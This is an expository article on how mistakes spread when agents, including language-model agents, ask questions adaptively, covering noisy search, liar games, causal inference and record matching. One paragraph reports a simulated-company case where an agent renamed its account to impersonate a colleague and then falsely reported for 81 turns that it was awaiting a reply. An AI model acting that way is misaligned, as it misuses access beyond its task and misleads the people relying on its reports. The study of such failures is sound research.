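# How errors spread when an agent explores and asks questions, and how the damage is limited

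## How an agent learns by asking and trying, and where mistakes enter

In computer science, an agent is a system that chooses an action or a question, observes what comes back, and chooses again. A doctor who orders one blood test and uses the result to pick the next is an agent in this sense. So is a robot finding its way through a building, or a language model that searches the web and runs programs for a user. An agent's answer source is whatever replies to its questions, whether that is a person, a tool, another language model or the environment.

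Learning by asking and trying is efficient because each question builds on earlier answers. But the agent chooses each question based on what it already believes, so a false belief can determine which evidence it collects next. A pollster who reads the same list of questions to a thousand people avoids this risk and can tolerate some bad replies, because no reply changes the next question. Mathematicians, economists and engineers studied parts of this problem long before language models began to carry out long tasks with tools.

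### The loop of asking, observing and updating

The standard mathematical description comes from operations research. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) introduces it with the example of a robot in an office building. The robot's wheels are unreliable, so it sometimes overshoots a turn, and its sensors sometimes register a T-junction as an L-junction. It never observes its location directly, so it keeps a belief state, which assigns a probability to each possible state of the world. After every action and observation, one part of the robot's program updates the belief state, and another part uses it to choose the next action.

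Keeping only the most probable location would be simpler, but it would discard the robot's uncertainty. A robot that is nearly sure it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor has good reason to stop and read a sign on the wall. It would have no reason to do so if it had kept only the fourth floor as a possibility.

The framework does not distinguish between actions that gather information and actions that change the world, because in general every action does both. For example, stopping to ask for directions gives a robot information but also delays it, while driving on may cause a crash that reveals a dead end.

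Bayes' rule governs the revision. For an observation *o* and a possible state *s*, when the action itself has left the world unchanged:

new belief in *s* = (probability of *o* if *s* is true × old belief in *s*) ÷ (overall probability of *o*)

Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of an agent that faces two doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. Opening the door with the reward earns 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. The agent can also listen, at a loss of 1 point, and it hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. It starts with a belief of 0.5 that the tiger is behind the left door. If it hears the tiger on the left, that belief rises to (0.85 × 0.5) ÷ (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85. A second sound from the left raises it to 0.97.

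Now suppose the tiger was actually on the right and the first sound misled the agent. A correct sound brings the belief back to exactly 0.5, and two more correct sounds take it to 0.97 for the right-hand door, so the mistake only makes the agent listen longer. If the game continues indefinitely, the best policy is to keep listening until one side leads by two sounds. An agent that follows this policy opens the tiger's door about 3% of the time. If its hearing is only 65% accurate, the agent needs a lead of five.

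The same loop describes agents built on large language models. *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the framework to models that must ask questions to solve a puzzle. Such a model's belief state is implicit in its written reasoning and internal activations rather than stored as a table of probabilities, and its updates only approximate Bayes' rule. An observer can compare the model with an ideal reasoner who saw the same answers, but cannot read the model's belief state exactly.

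### What makes a question worth asking

In the game of twenty questions, one player thinks of something and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. If a question splits the remaining candidates evenly, either answer rules out half of them. Twenty such questions can single out one candidate among 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. Guessing candidates one by one could take about a million questions.

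Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, built on Claude Shannon's theory of communication to turn this intuition into a general measure of how much information an experiment provides, given what the experimenter believed beforehand. The measure is usually defined using entropy, which is the uncertainty in a belief state, measured in bits. With *n* equally likely candidates, the entropy is log₂ *n*, so a million candidates give about 20 bits. The expected information gain of a question is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the answer, with each possible answer weighted by its probability.

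A yes-or-no question that splits equally likely candidates in half gains one bit if the answer is reliable. With eight such candidates, asking "is it the third one?" gains only 0.54 of a bit, because the answer is probably no. Unreliable answers give less information. If the agent thinks the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, listening once gains 0.39 of a bit at 85% accuracy and 0.07 of a bit at 65%.

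All these figures are expected values based on the agent's own beliefs, so they can mislead when a belief is wrong. If the agent overestimates its source's reliability, it also overestimates the gain from asking. If it has wrongly ruled out the true candidate, the highest-scoring question may only distinguish between false ones. The severity of these errors depends partly on whether the agent uses hard elimination, which permanently discards every candidate that an answer contradicts, or a soft update, which only lowers the probability of those candidates.

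### Watching a variable and setting it

Agents often need to learn what causes what, and how they collect data can matter more for this than how much they collect. A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. Whether an effect counts as direct depends on which variables are in the diagram, since adding an intermediate step can turn one arrow into two.

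In a worked example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), Cheryl has a potassium deficiency on one day in five, without noticing it. On those days she eats a banana on the way to work with probability 0.9 and gets a migraine with probability 0.9. On other days both probabilities are 0.1. The graph has an arrow from the deficiency, the common cause, to each of the other two variables, and no arrow between banana and migraine.

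Someone who only watches Cheryl will see that she gets a migraine on about 65% of the days she eats a banana and 12% of the days she doesn't. Bananas don't cause her migraines, but the observer would naturally conclude that they do. Watching for another thousand days wouldn't correct this mistake, because it would only let the observer estimate the two percentages more precisely.

If a coin toss decides whether Cheryl eats a banana, her migraine rate is 26% either way, which shows that the earlier conclusion was false. Setting a variable and observing the effect is called an intervention. In the graph, it removes the arrows that normally run into the variable, so the deficiency no longer affects whether she eats a banana. Randomised trials of medicines work on the same principle.

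An action that an agent chose can still fail to be a clean intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes a hypothetical experimenter who sets a barometer's dial by hand, but checks the air pressure first and sets the dial to match. The dial will still agree with the arrival of storms, though it doesn't cause them. An action can also affect the outcome through a route other than the one being tested, as when a useless drug seems to work because being treated makes patients feel better. The barometer case is relevant to learning agents because they normally choose each action after looking at the situation. Unless something breaks the link between the situation and the action, whatever prompted the action may also explain the result.

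### Four places where a mistake can enter

Suppose an agent has to find out why an office's wireless network fails on some afternoons. Its inquiry can go wrong in four places.

The answer source may be wrong. The agent asks a technician when the firm last replaced the router, and the technician misremembers.

The agent may misread a correct answer. If the router's log gives times in Greenwich Mean Time and the agent takes them for local time, it will look for a cause at the wrong hour. Asking for the log again doesn't help, because the agent will probably misread it the same way. Fabrication, where an agent asserts a result it never observed, also makes the belief state depart from the evidence even though no source was wrong.

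The agent may draw a wrong causal conclusion from answers that it read correctly. For example, the network tends to fail when the large screen in the meeting room is on. Both happen when the office is full, but the agent concludes that the screen causes the failures.

An agent may also act wrongly and change what it is studying. For example, an agent studying a network might reset the router, which wipes the log and restores the factory settings. After that, even true answers about the network describe it as the agent has changed it.

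Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe a case of this last kind that occurred in a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner, over the company's chat system, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The false name was still in the system when the run ended. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an early action that nobody can reverse, such as a wrong one, also limits which corrections are possible later.

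These mistakes damage different parts of the loop. A wrong answer gives the agent a bad observation to use in Bayes' rule, and a misreading makes it use an observation it never received. A wrong causal conclusion does more lasting harm, because it distorts the probabilities the agent uses to interpret every later observation. A wrong action changes the state of the world that the belief is about. Kaelbling and colleagues assume that the agent plans with a complete and correct model of how the world behaves. Under that assumption, Bayes' rule properly accounts for unreliable answers and for actions that sometimes misfire, but it doesn't account for mistakes in the model.

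### Fault, error and failure

Engineers of reliable computers have long distinguished between failures, errors and faults, all of which people might call "mistakes" in everyday speech. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) define a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause, or supposed cause, of an error. In the office, the technician's false answer is the fault, and the agent's belief that the router is nearly new is the error. Ordering a part that the office does not need because of that belief would be the failure.

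Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors never cause a failure. The agent may never need the false belief, later information may overwrite it, or some redundancy in the system, planned or accidental, may stop it from affecting the result. An undetected error can also cause further errors. A false date for the router might lead the agent to rule out worn hardware, then suspect the software, and then read an ordinary warning message as proof.

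Errors also pass between systems. When one component relies on another, a failure in the component it relies on becomes an external fault for it. The technician's wrong date ends one chain of errors and starts another in the agent, and the agent's report may start a third in whoever reads it.

Wang and colleagues apply the three terms to language-model agents, which raise a problem that was rare in older computer systems. An agent's note to itself can pass an ordinary integrity check, which confirms that a stored item is intact, and still be false, because its correctness depends on where it came from and what it means.

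### When a mistake washes out

In the tiger problem, a misleading sound does no lasting harm, but only because several conditions hold. Errors in the sounds are independent, so repeated listening exposes them. The agent knows how accurate its hearing is. It keeps listening until the evidence is strong, whichever door it currently thinks hides the tiger, and listening does not move the tiger.

The result changes if any of these conditions fails. If an echo makes every sound seem to come from the left, the error is persistent, meaning that it recurs whenever the agent puts the same question to the same source. After two sounds the agent is 97% sure that the tiger is behind the left-hand door, wherever the tiger actually is, and further listening makes the agent surer. If the agent's hearing is 65% accurate but the agent assumes 85%, it still stops listening when one side leads by two sounds.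 It is still 97% sure of its answer, but it is wrong about 22% of the time.

A false belief can also keep an agent from getting the evidence that would correct it. A diner who wrongly thinks a restaurant is bad does not go back, so never learns otherwise. Economists call such a belief self-confirming because it leads to choices whose results never contradict it.

More data help in some of these cases and are useless or harmful in others, depending on how much the mistake affects the later data. The question is therefore when a mistake fades as data accumulate, and when it persists because it shapes the data that follow.

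## Asking questions when some answers are wrong

Suppose the agent studying the office network has narrowed the fault down to eight equally likely causes. If every answer is true, it can find the right one with three questions that each rule out half of the remaining causes. But if each answer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the damage from a wrong answer depends on what the agent does with the causes that the answer contradicts.

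### Hard elimination and soft updates

Under hard elimination, the agent rules out four causes after the first answer, two after the second and one after the third. The true cause survives only if all three answers are right, which happens 0.9³ = 72.9% of the time. In the other 27.1% of cases, the agent names a false cause. It can't detect the error from the answers, because every possible set of three answers fits exactly one cause.

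An agent that makes soft updates multiplies the probability of each cause by 0.9 if the cause agrees with the answer and by 0.1 if it doesn't, then rescales the results so they add up to one. After three answers, the cause that agrees with all of them has a probability of 72.9%. The three causes that disagree with one answer have 8.1% each, the three that disagree with two have 0.9% each, and the one that disagrees with all three has 0.1%.

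At this point both agents would name the same cause and be wrong equally often. The soft update helps when the agent asks a fourth question. Suppose it asks whether the leading cause is the right one, and the answer is again 90% reliable. A "yes" raises that cause's probability to 96%, while a "no" leaves it tied with its three nearest rivals at 23% each, so the agent has to keep asking. After hard elimination, a "no" would leave the agent with no candidates.

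*The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (Nowak, 2009) analyses both procedures for any finite list of hypotheses and any set of yes-or-no questions. In the hard version, the agent picks the question that splits the surviving hypotheses most evenly. In the soft version, it picks the question that splits the probability most evenly, so a hypothesis with low probability still has a little influence on the next question.

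### The Rényi–Ulam game

Protecting against wrong answers takes extra questions. The mathematician Alfréd Rényi studied a version of twenty questions with wrong answers in 1961, but few people noticed his paper. Stanisław Ulam raised the problem again in his 1976 autobiography. In his version, one player thinks of a number between one and a million, and the other has to find it with yes-or-no questions, one of which may be answered with a lie. Osthus and Watkinson (2007) recount the solution's history in *A Simple Solution to Ulam's Liar Game with One Lie*. An observation by Elwyn Berlekamp showed that at least 25 questions were necessary, later work showed that 26 were enough, and Andrzej Pelc then proved that 25 are enough.

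The state of the game consists of how many numbers fit every answer so far (*a*) and how many contradict exactly one answer (*b*). At the start, *a* = 1,000,000 and *b* = 0. Contradicting two answers rules a number out, because the answerer can lie only once. The questioner wins when only one number remains.

The lower bound comes from counting the ways in which the game could still go. If *j* questions remain, a number that fits every answer could be the secret in *j* + 1 ways, because the answerer may tell the truth from now on or lie at any one of the *j* questions. A number that contradicts one answer could be the secret in only one way, because the lie is already spent. The total is therefore

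*a* × (*j* + 1) + *b*

Each question divides this total between "yes" and "no". An answerer who has not fixed a number in advance can always give the reply that leaves the larger part, so in the worst case a question removes at most half. The questioner can therefore be sure of finding one of *n* numbers with *q* questions only if *n* × (*q* + 1) is at most 2^*q*. For a million numbers and 24 questions, the left side is 25,000,000 and the right side is 16,777,216, so 24 questions are too few. With 25 questions, the left side is 26,000,000 and the right side is 33,554,432, which meets the condition.

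Osthus and Watkinson give an explicit strategy for winning in 25 questions, which the bound alone does not provide. The questioner first asks for the number's 20 binary digits, one at a time. This leaves one number that fits all the answers and 20 others that each contradict one of them. The questioner adds six dummy candidates so that the possibilities divide exactly, then asks whether the secret is in a group containing the leading number and 11 of the others. If the reply is "no", the answerer must already have lied, and four halving questions find the secret among the 16 remaining candidates. If it is "yes", the leading number and the 11 others remain, and the questioner splits them in the same way.

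Protecting against one lie thus takes five extra questions. Asking every question twice, and a third time where the two replies disagree, could take 41 questions in total. Five extra questions are enough because each tests many earlier answers at once.

According to Dagan, Filmus and colleagues (2018) in *The entropy of lies*, finding one number among *n* takes roughly log₂ *n* + *k* log₂ log₂ *n* questions when up to *k* answers may be lies. For a million numbers, that is about four extra questions per lie. A searcher can notice a lie without repeating every question. Suppose the secret number is below 500,000 but the answerer says it is above. The search moves into the upper half, where every true answer is "lower". If all the answers were true, a run of *r* such answers would have a probability of 2^−*r*, so a long run is suspicious. Their algorithm looks back after a short delay, and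 if the pattern is suspicious, it asks the original question 2*k* + 1 times, takes the majority answer and resumes from there.

Choosing each question based on earlier answers lets one mistake lead to others, but it also helps the questioner tolerate more wrong answers. Dagan and colleagues report results by Pelc and by Joel Spencer and Peter Winkler on a game in which up to a fixed share of all the answers may be lies. A questioner who must write every question in advance can win only if that share is no more than a quarter. One who chooses questions during the game can win if the share is below a third. If the limit also applies at every stage of the game, so that the answerer cannot save lies for the end, the questioner can tolerate any share below a half.

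### Random errors

Most answer sources make mistakes without planning them. If each answer is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the rest, the problem becomes one of communication. *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022) treats the unknown number as a message and each question as one use of a noisy channel, which flips a bit with probability *p*. Shannon's theory gives the most information that such a channel can carry per use, known as its capacity. It is 1 − H(*p*), where

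H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

At a 10% error rate the capacity is 0.53 of a bit. Identifying one of a million candidates takes 19.9 bits, so the search needs about 19.9 ÷ 0.53, or 38 questions. For large searches, driving the chance of error toward zero requires this many questions, and this many are enough, up to smaller terms. The number of questions rises steeply as answers get worse, to about 72 at a 20% error rate and 168 at 30%.

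A soft version of binary search comes close to this limit. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015) traces it to Horstein, who imagined a sender transmitting a number over a noisy line. The searcher gives every candidate a weight and asks whether the target lies above or below the point that divides the total weight in half. It then raises the weights on the side the answer favours and lowers the others. After a wrong answer, the side containing the target keeps a tenth of the weight, and later answers can raise it again.

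The searcher also has to pay for the confidence it wants. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) proves that a search with a tolerated risk of error δ needs, on average and for large *n*, about

(1 − δ) × log₂ *n* ÷ (1 − H(*p*)) + 2 log₂(1/δ) ÷ ((1 − 2*p*) × log₂((1 − *p*)/*p*))

With a million candidates, a 10% error rate and a tolerated risk of 1%, the first part is about 37 questions and the second about 5. The second part covers the questions needed to compare the target with its two immediate neighbours, which are the hardest candidates to tell from it. Practical guarantees are somewhat looser. *Noisy searching* (Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański, 2021) gives an algorithm for a slightly richer kind of question, where the reply can also confirm that the searcher has found the target. Its bound for the same case is 52 questions on average.

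Majority voting does much worse. If the agent asks each of 20 halving questions three times and takes the majority answer, that answer is wrong 2.8% of the time. All 20 have to be right, and the chance of that is 0.972²⁰, or 57%, so the agent still fails about 43% of the time after 60 questions.

| Method, at a 10% error rate | Questions | Chance of naming the wrong number |
|---|---|---|
| Each question once | 20 | 88% |
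| Majority of three | 60 | 43% |
| Majority of five | 100 | 16% |
| Majority of eleven | 220 | 0.6% |
| Soft updates, theoretical limit | about 42 | 1% |

Voting wastes questions in two ways. It checks every answer equally, even those that later answers would have confirmed anyway. It also ignores the margin of each vote. A three-to-nothing vote is wrong about once in 730 times and a two-to-one vote once in ten, yet the agent treats both as settled. Nowak shows that his guarantee for repeated questions is worse than the one for soft updates by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of questions. He conjectures that no method based on repetition can avoid this gap.

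These results do not require errors to be equally likely on both sides of the target. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) proves a bound of the same form for sources whose error rates differ. If a source says "yes" 10% of the time on one side and 40% on the other, each answer gives about 0.09 bits of information, so finding one number among a million would take more than 200 questions.

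### When asking again does not help

All the calculations for random errors assume that errors are independent. *Optimal Decision Tree and Adaptive Submodular Ranking with Noisy Outcomes* (2023) instead studies persistent errors, where repeating a question gives the same answer. In some settings, the question cannot be repeated at all. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) points out that doctors often cannot realistically repeat a test on a patient.

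A persistent error can also make an agent overconfident, as the echo did in the tiger problem. Suppose the technician is right about such things 90% of the time and gives the same date for the router three times. An agent that treats the three replies as independent calculates odds of 729 to 1 that the date is correct. If the technician is recalling the same memory each time, the odds are still 9 to 1. The second part of the formula for confidence is vulnerable in the same way, because the agent keeps repeating comparisons with the same two neighbours near the end of a search.

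The remedy is to ask something different. In the office, the agent could look up the router's serial number, which doesn't depend on anyone's memory. The work on noisy decision trees assumes that for any two hypotheses, at least one test reliably tells them apart. Without some assumption of this kind, no number of questions would be enough.

Asking a different question helps less if its answer is likely to be wrong for the same reason as the first. *AFFORDANCE20Q* (2026) tests how well language models identify hidden objects by asking another language model about their physical properties. It compared the answering model's answers to 300 questions with human labels. The errors were concentrated in questions that compared the object's size with that of something else, such as whether it is larger than a shoebox. An agent that doubted the answer about the shoebox and then asked about a suitcase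 would probably get an answer that was unreliable for the same reason.

### An unknown error rate

The theory also usually assumes that the searcher knows how often the source is wrong. *An Efficient Noisy Binary Search in Graphs via Median Approximation* (2020) states this assumption explicitly. In the tiger problem, an agent that overestimated how accurate its hearing was stopped listening too soon.

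Nowak's analysis shows that it is safer to overestimate the error rate of answers than to underestimate it. His soft update uses an assumed error rate β, and its guarantees of fast convergence require β to be greater than the true rate. Suppose a false hypothesis and the true one imply different answers to a question. If the true error rate is 10% and the agent assumes 20%, each answer multiplies the odds of the false hypothesis against the true one by 0.63 on average. If the agent assumes 5%, the average factor is 1.95, because each wrong answer multiplies those odds by 19. Rare, very damaging runs dominate that average, and with enough questions the true hypothesis would usually still end up with the higher odds, but the agent may become confident and stop before then. Assuming too high an error rate mainly makes the agent ask extra questions.

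The true cause may also be missing from the list of candidates from the start. For this case, Nowak suggests using a third of the questions for the adaptive search and a third for questions drawn at random. Each set produces a hypothesis, and the last third goes to questions on which the two hypotheses disagree. With 300 questions, the expected error rate of the final choice is at most ten percentage points above that of the better hypothesis. The random questions are a safeguard because no earlier belief influenced their selection.

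### Language models as questioners

Language models have difficulty with such games even when every answer is true. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Flash problems that lacked one or more necessary facts, and let them ask for those facts one at a time. The models often stopped asking before they had enough facts to determine the answer. In logic problems with two missing facts, they underestimated how much was missing about four times as often as they overestimated it. Stopping early is especially risky when answers may be wrong, because it skips the extra questions that expose errors.

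*AFFORDANCE20Q* also suggests that the questioner is often weaker than the answerer. Without added guidance, the questioning models identified 23% to 38% of the objects. Replacing the answering model, Qwen3-14B, with GPT-5 changed the success rates by at most 2.6 percentage points, although the two answering models may share some errors.

Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Game of Thought*, tried to improve the questions themselves. They treat twenty questions as a contest against an opponent who picks the item hardest to find. At each step, a language model proposes three candidate questions. The program looks three steps ahead, then chooses among the questions at random, with probabilities calculated to limit the worst case. For example, with three items and three questions that each single out one item, any fixed order takes two questions in the worst case. Choosing the first question at random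 finds every item in 1.67 questions on average.

With GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, the method needed 11.8 questions in the worst case to find the hidden item among 128, where perfect halving would take seven. Prompting the model to ask good questions took 16.2. The worst case here covers only the choice of hidden item, because Cui and colleagues assume that every answer is true. Their program discards every item that an answer contradicts. The questions beyond seven come from uneven splits and give no protection against a wrong answer.

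Wang and Mahjoubfar (2026), in *AMIGO*, tested directly what a false answer does. A model sees a gallery of similar dresses and has up to 20 yes-or-no questions to find the one that the answer source has secretly picked. The rules forbid easy questions, such as those about colour, and tell the model to keep asking if the answers seem inconsistent. The answer source is itself a vision-language model, and a fashion expert agreed with it on 95.2% of 500 sampled answers. Wang and Mahjoubfar took games that a model had won with sound evidence, flipped one randomly chosen answer, and let the model continue from there. Averaged over five levels of difficulty, the models still found the right dress at these rates:

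| Model | Recovery after one flipped answer |
|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 51.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 37.4% |
| Gemma4-12B | 33.8% |
| Step3-VL-10B | 29.9% |

The number in each name gives the model's size in billions of parameters, and size clearly did not determine the outcome. More reasoning didn't help either. At the strictest level of similarity, turning on Gemma4-31B's thinking mode lowered its recovery rate from 54.5% to 50.0%.

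In principle, the models had room to recover. The largest galleries averaged about 26 candidates, and by the counting bound, a questioner facing that many candidates and one lie needs eight questions. That calculation assumes that the questions divide the gallery almost perfectly and that the questioner knows at most one answer is false, and neither was true of the models. The recovery rates also cover only the few games the models had already won. On sound evidence, Step3-VL-10B won about ten of its 770 games with the largest galleries, so its recovery rate at that level is very uncertain. All five models are open-weight, and stronger ones may recover more often.

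One way to improve recovery is to keep the soft beliefs outside the language model. Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026) do this in *Where Did We Go Wrong?* for conversations in which a model has misread an answer and ruled out what the user wanted. After a wrong guess, their method, Loci, gives each possible target a probability based on how many of the model's earlier readings it contradicts. The chance that a given reading was wrong is then the total probability of the targets it excluded. In the eight-cause example, if the user rejects the leading cause, each of the three answers has a 37% chance of being wrong. These chances add up to more than 100% because more than one answer may be wrong.

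Loci drops a reading that is very probably wrong and checks a doubtful one with the user. In twenty-questions games played by Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, recovering from a misreading took 8.1 further interactions on average, compared with 41.8 for starting again. The same model was poor at finding its own mistakes. Recovery was 41% shorter on average when Loci chose which readings to check than when the model chose. Morosini and colleagues suggest that whatever caused the model to misread an answer may also distort its diagnosis of the mistake. In their tests the user's reply to a check was always correct, which makes checking look better than it would be if some replies were wrong.

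Some answers also matter far more than others. An agent may use one accepted answer to infer many more, which *How Much Does One Wrong Answer Cost?* (2026) analyses, or to set a rule for everything that follows, as in *LevelFirst* (Ma, 2026). Ma's program sorts a collection of images into groups using ten answers from a user, whom Ma simulated from the images' labels. The first three answers concern how fine the groups should be, for instance whether fire trucks and garbage trucks belong together, and the majority sets the default for the rest of the collection. Each of the other seven decides whether to merge two groups. The program chooses all ten questions by fixed rules.

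Ma flipped each answer independently with a set probability and scored the groups on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. The average score fell from 75.4 with no errors to 73.1 at a 10% error rate, 70.9 at 20% and 68.2 at 30%. Without any answers, it was 66.3. At 10%, the default came out wrong in about 7% of runs. Those runs lost 8.7 points on average, compared with 1.8 for the others, and accounted for a quarter of the total loss. A majority of three gives weak protection when the correct answers are split two to one, because a 10% error rate reverses that majority 17% of the time.

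Ma also tried two ways of checking a split vote without exceeding ten answers. Asking about two further categories did not help, because those categories were less informative and the answers sometimes overturned a correct default. At a 10% error rate, repeating the same three questions and dropping inconsistent answers raised the score from 73.1 to 73.7, but it also raised the share of runs with a wrong default from 6.9% to 9.2%. The small gain in score also relied on errors being independent each time a question was repeated. Ma expects real users to err most often on names that are easy to confuse, and repeating the question would probably do little to correct those mistakes.

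## How many conclusions one wrong answer corrupts

Agents can skip questions whose answers follow from earlier ones. Suppose a library wants to find which of its 100 catalogue records describe the same book. Comparing every pair takes 4,950 questions. If all 100 describe one book, 99 comparisons are enough, because "A matches B" and "B matches C" imply "A matches C".

Skipping a question also removes a chance to notice a mistake. Suppose records A, B and C describe the same book. The answer source correctly says that A matches B, then wrongly says that B doesn't match C. The agent infers that A doesn't match C either, so one wrong answer has produced two wrong conclusions. If the agent had also asked about A and C, a correct reply would have contradicted the other two answers. Without that reply, the agent's conclusions are consistent, so checking them for contradictions won't reveal the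 mistake.

### Single-error damage

In *How Much Does One Wrong Answer Cost?*, Gui and Shen calculate how far a wrong answer spreads. They study a greedy procedure that goes through the questions in some order. The agent skips a question if the answers accepted so far imply its answer. Otherwise the agent asks, accepts the reply and never reconsiders it, whereas an agent that makes soft updates could revise it later. They compare this procedure with asking every question and keeping every answer, even where the answers contradict each other.

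The single-error damage of a question is the expected number of final conclusions that are wrong when the source would answer that question wrongly and every other question correctly. It includes conclusions that the agent inferred, and it counts as zero in any run where the agent skips the question. If each of *n* answers is wrong independently with a small probability ε, then

expected number of wrong conclusions ≈ ε × (total single-error damage of all *n* questions)

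An agent that asks every question reaches ε × *n* wrong conclusions. Skipping questions doesn't reduce accuracy if the average damage is 1, but it triples the number of wrong conclusions if the average damage is 3.

The approximation ignores runs with two or more wrong answers, which become rare as ε shrinks. Gui and Shen's bound on the resulting approximation error is loose. With 100 questions, it guarantees that this error is below a tenth of ε × *n* only if fewer than about one answer in 150,000 is wrong, so they also ran simulations at much higher rates of wrong answers.

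### Simple implications

Suppose an agent has four questions about an object: is it a spaniel, is it a dog, is it a mammal, and is it an animal? A "yes" to any of them implies "yes" to all the more general ones, and a "no" implies "no" to all the more specific ones. The object is a toy robot, so every correct answer is "no", but the source would wrongly say it is a spaniel if asked.

If the agent asks about spaniels first, it accepts the wrong answer and infers that the robot is also a dog, a mammal and an animal, which makes four wrong conclusions. If it asks any of the other three questions first, the correct "no" implies that the robot isn't a spaniel, so the agent never asks the spaniel question. In a random order, the spaniel question comes first a quarter of the time, so the average number of wrong conclusions is 4 × 1/4 = 1.

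An error that would corrupt *k* facts conflicts with a correct answer about any of the other *k* − 1, so the agent accepts it only if it asks that question first among the *k*. In a random order, this has a probability of 1/*k*, so the error corrupts one fact on average. Gui and Shen prove this for every set of rules that each link at most two facts, including rules such as "these two can't both be true". As long as errors are rare, asking in a random order and skipping questions whose answers can be inferred therefore produces no more wrong conclusions on average than asking everything.

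The average doesn't show the difference in risk, though. When the agent asks everything, one wrong answer always produces one wrong conclusion. When it skips questions, a wrong answer usually does no harm but occasionally corrupts all *k* facts together.

A fixed order can also do much better or worse than a random one. For the four questions about the object, the total single-error damage is:

| Order of questions | Toy robot (every answer is "no") | Real spaniel (every answer is "yes") |
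|---|---|---|
| Most specific first | 10 | 1 |
| Random | 4 | 4 |
| Most general first | 1 | 10 |
| Ask everything | 4 | 4 |

Asking general questions first protects the agent against a false "yes", because an early correct "no" settles every more specific question. But a false "no" also settles those questions, so this order leaves the agent exposed to that error. The best order therefore depends on which answers are more likely to be true and whether the source tends to err towards "yes" or "no".

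### Rules with several premises

Many useful rules have two conditions, for example "if X is a kind of Y, and Ys have some feature, then X has that feature". Suppose an agent asks whether a bat is a bird, and the source wrongly says yes. For each of four features (beaks, feathers, gizzards and egg-laying), the agent also asks whether birds have it and whether bats have it. That makes nine questions and four rules, and all four rules rely on the wrong answer.

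The agent skips the question and avoids this error only if two earlier answers have taught it, for the same feature, that birds have it and that bats don't. When it asks questions in a random order, it accepts the wrong answer 41% of the time. It then draws one false conclusion for each of the four features. For example, it infers that bats have beaks if it already knows that birds do, or that birds have no beaks if it already knows that bats don't. Including the original error, the agent reaches five wrong conclusions each time it accepts the answer, for an average of 0.41 × 5, or about 2.

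For *k* rules with *s* premises each, the damage of an error in the shared premise is

(*k* + 1) × ∫₀¹ (1 − *u*^*s*)^*k* d*u*

Here *u* is the shared question's position in the order, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The probability that the other *s* facts in a given rule have all come up by then is *u*^*s*, so the probability that none of the *k* rules can yet expose the error is (1 − *u*^*s*)^*k*. For rules with two premises, the average number of corrupted facts grows roughly with the square root of *k*. An error in a premise shared by 1,024 such rules corrupts 28 facts on average, or 91 if each rule has three premises.

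The other eight questions in the bat example each have a damage of 1, so the total for all nine rises only from 9 to about 10. The extra risk comes from one question, so an agent that can make only one extra check should use it on that question.

The agent could also solve the problem by asking all nine questions and then choosing the consistent set of conclusions that changes the fewest answers. Giving up the claim that a bat is a bird takes one change, while keeping it would take four more. Gui and Shen show that, for simple implications, this method also corrects any single error that would corrupt three or more facts. However, the agent has to ask every question it could otherwise have skipped.

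### Matching records

The damage can be much larger when an agent matches records, and it depends heavily on which records the agent compares first. If every answer is correct, the agent asks exactly *m* − 1 questions about *m* records of the same book. Lines drawn between the pairs it compares form a tree, a diagram that connects all the records without a loop.

If the source wrongly says "different" for one of these pairs, the tree splits in two. The agent then separates every record in one part from every record in the other. With eight records, cutting off a single record produces 1 × 7 = 7 wrong pairs, while cutting the tree in half produces 4 × 4 = 16. A wrong answer about a pair outside the tree would do no damage, because the agent never asks about that pair.

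If the agent starts by comparing one record with all the others, the tree is a star, and any single error cuts off only one record. The total damage is 7 × 7 = 49. If it compares the records in a chain, the total is 7 + 12 + 15 + 16 + 15 + 12 + 7 = 84. Asking about all 28 pairs would bring the total to 28. Gui and Shen prove that, under the greedy procedure, no order does better than the star when errors are rare and equally likely for every pair.

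The gap widens with more records. For 100 records of one book, the average damage is:

| Order of comparisons | Average damage |
|---|---|
| One record against all the others first | 2.0 |
| Random | 9.7 |
| Most similar first, records scattered over a square | 16.5 |
| Most similar first, records scattered along a line | 33.7 |

Starting with the most similar records links each record to its near neighbours and creates long chains. An error in the middle of a chain separates many pairs. With correct answers, every order in the table takes 99 questions, so choosing the star requires no extra questions.

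The star kept its advantage when many answers were wrong. In 200 simulated runs with 100 records and a 10% error rate, the agent wrongly separated 17.4% of pairs with the star and 45.8% with a random order. At a 1% error rate, the figures were 1.9% and 8.2%. Asking about every pair would leave about 10% and 1% of pairs wrong, so even the best order roughly doubles the number of wrong conclusions in return for asking fewer questions. For the random order at the 10% error rate, extending the single-error calculation would give 97% of pairs wrongly separated. The actual share was smaller because several errors often separated the same pairs.

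An answer source can also make the opposite mistake and match records of two different books. Suppose each book has ten records, and the agent compares each new record with the first record of every group it has formed. If one record joins the wrong group, 19 pairs are wrong, because the agent matches that record with ten records of the other book and separates it from nine of its own. Correct "different" answers keep a single such error from affecting any third book, however many books the library has.

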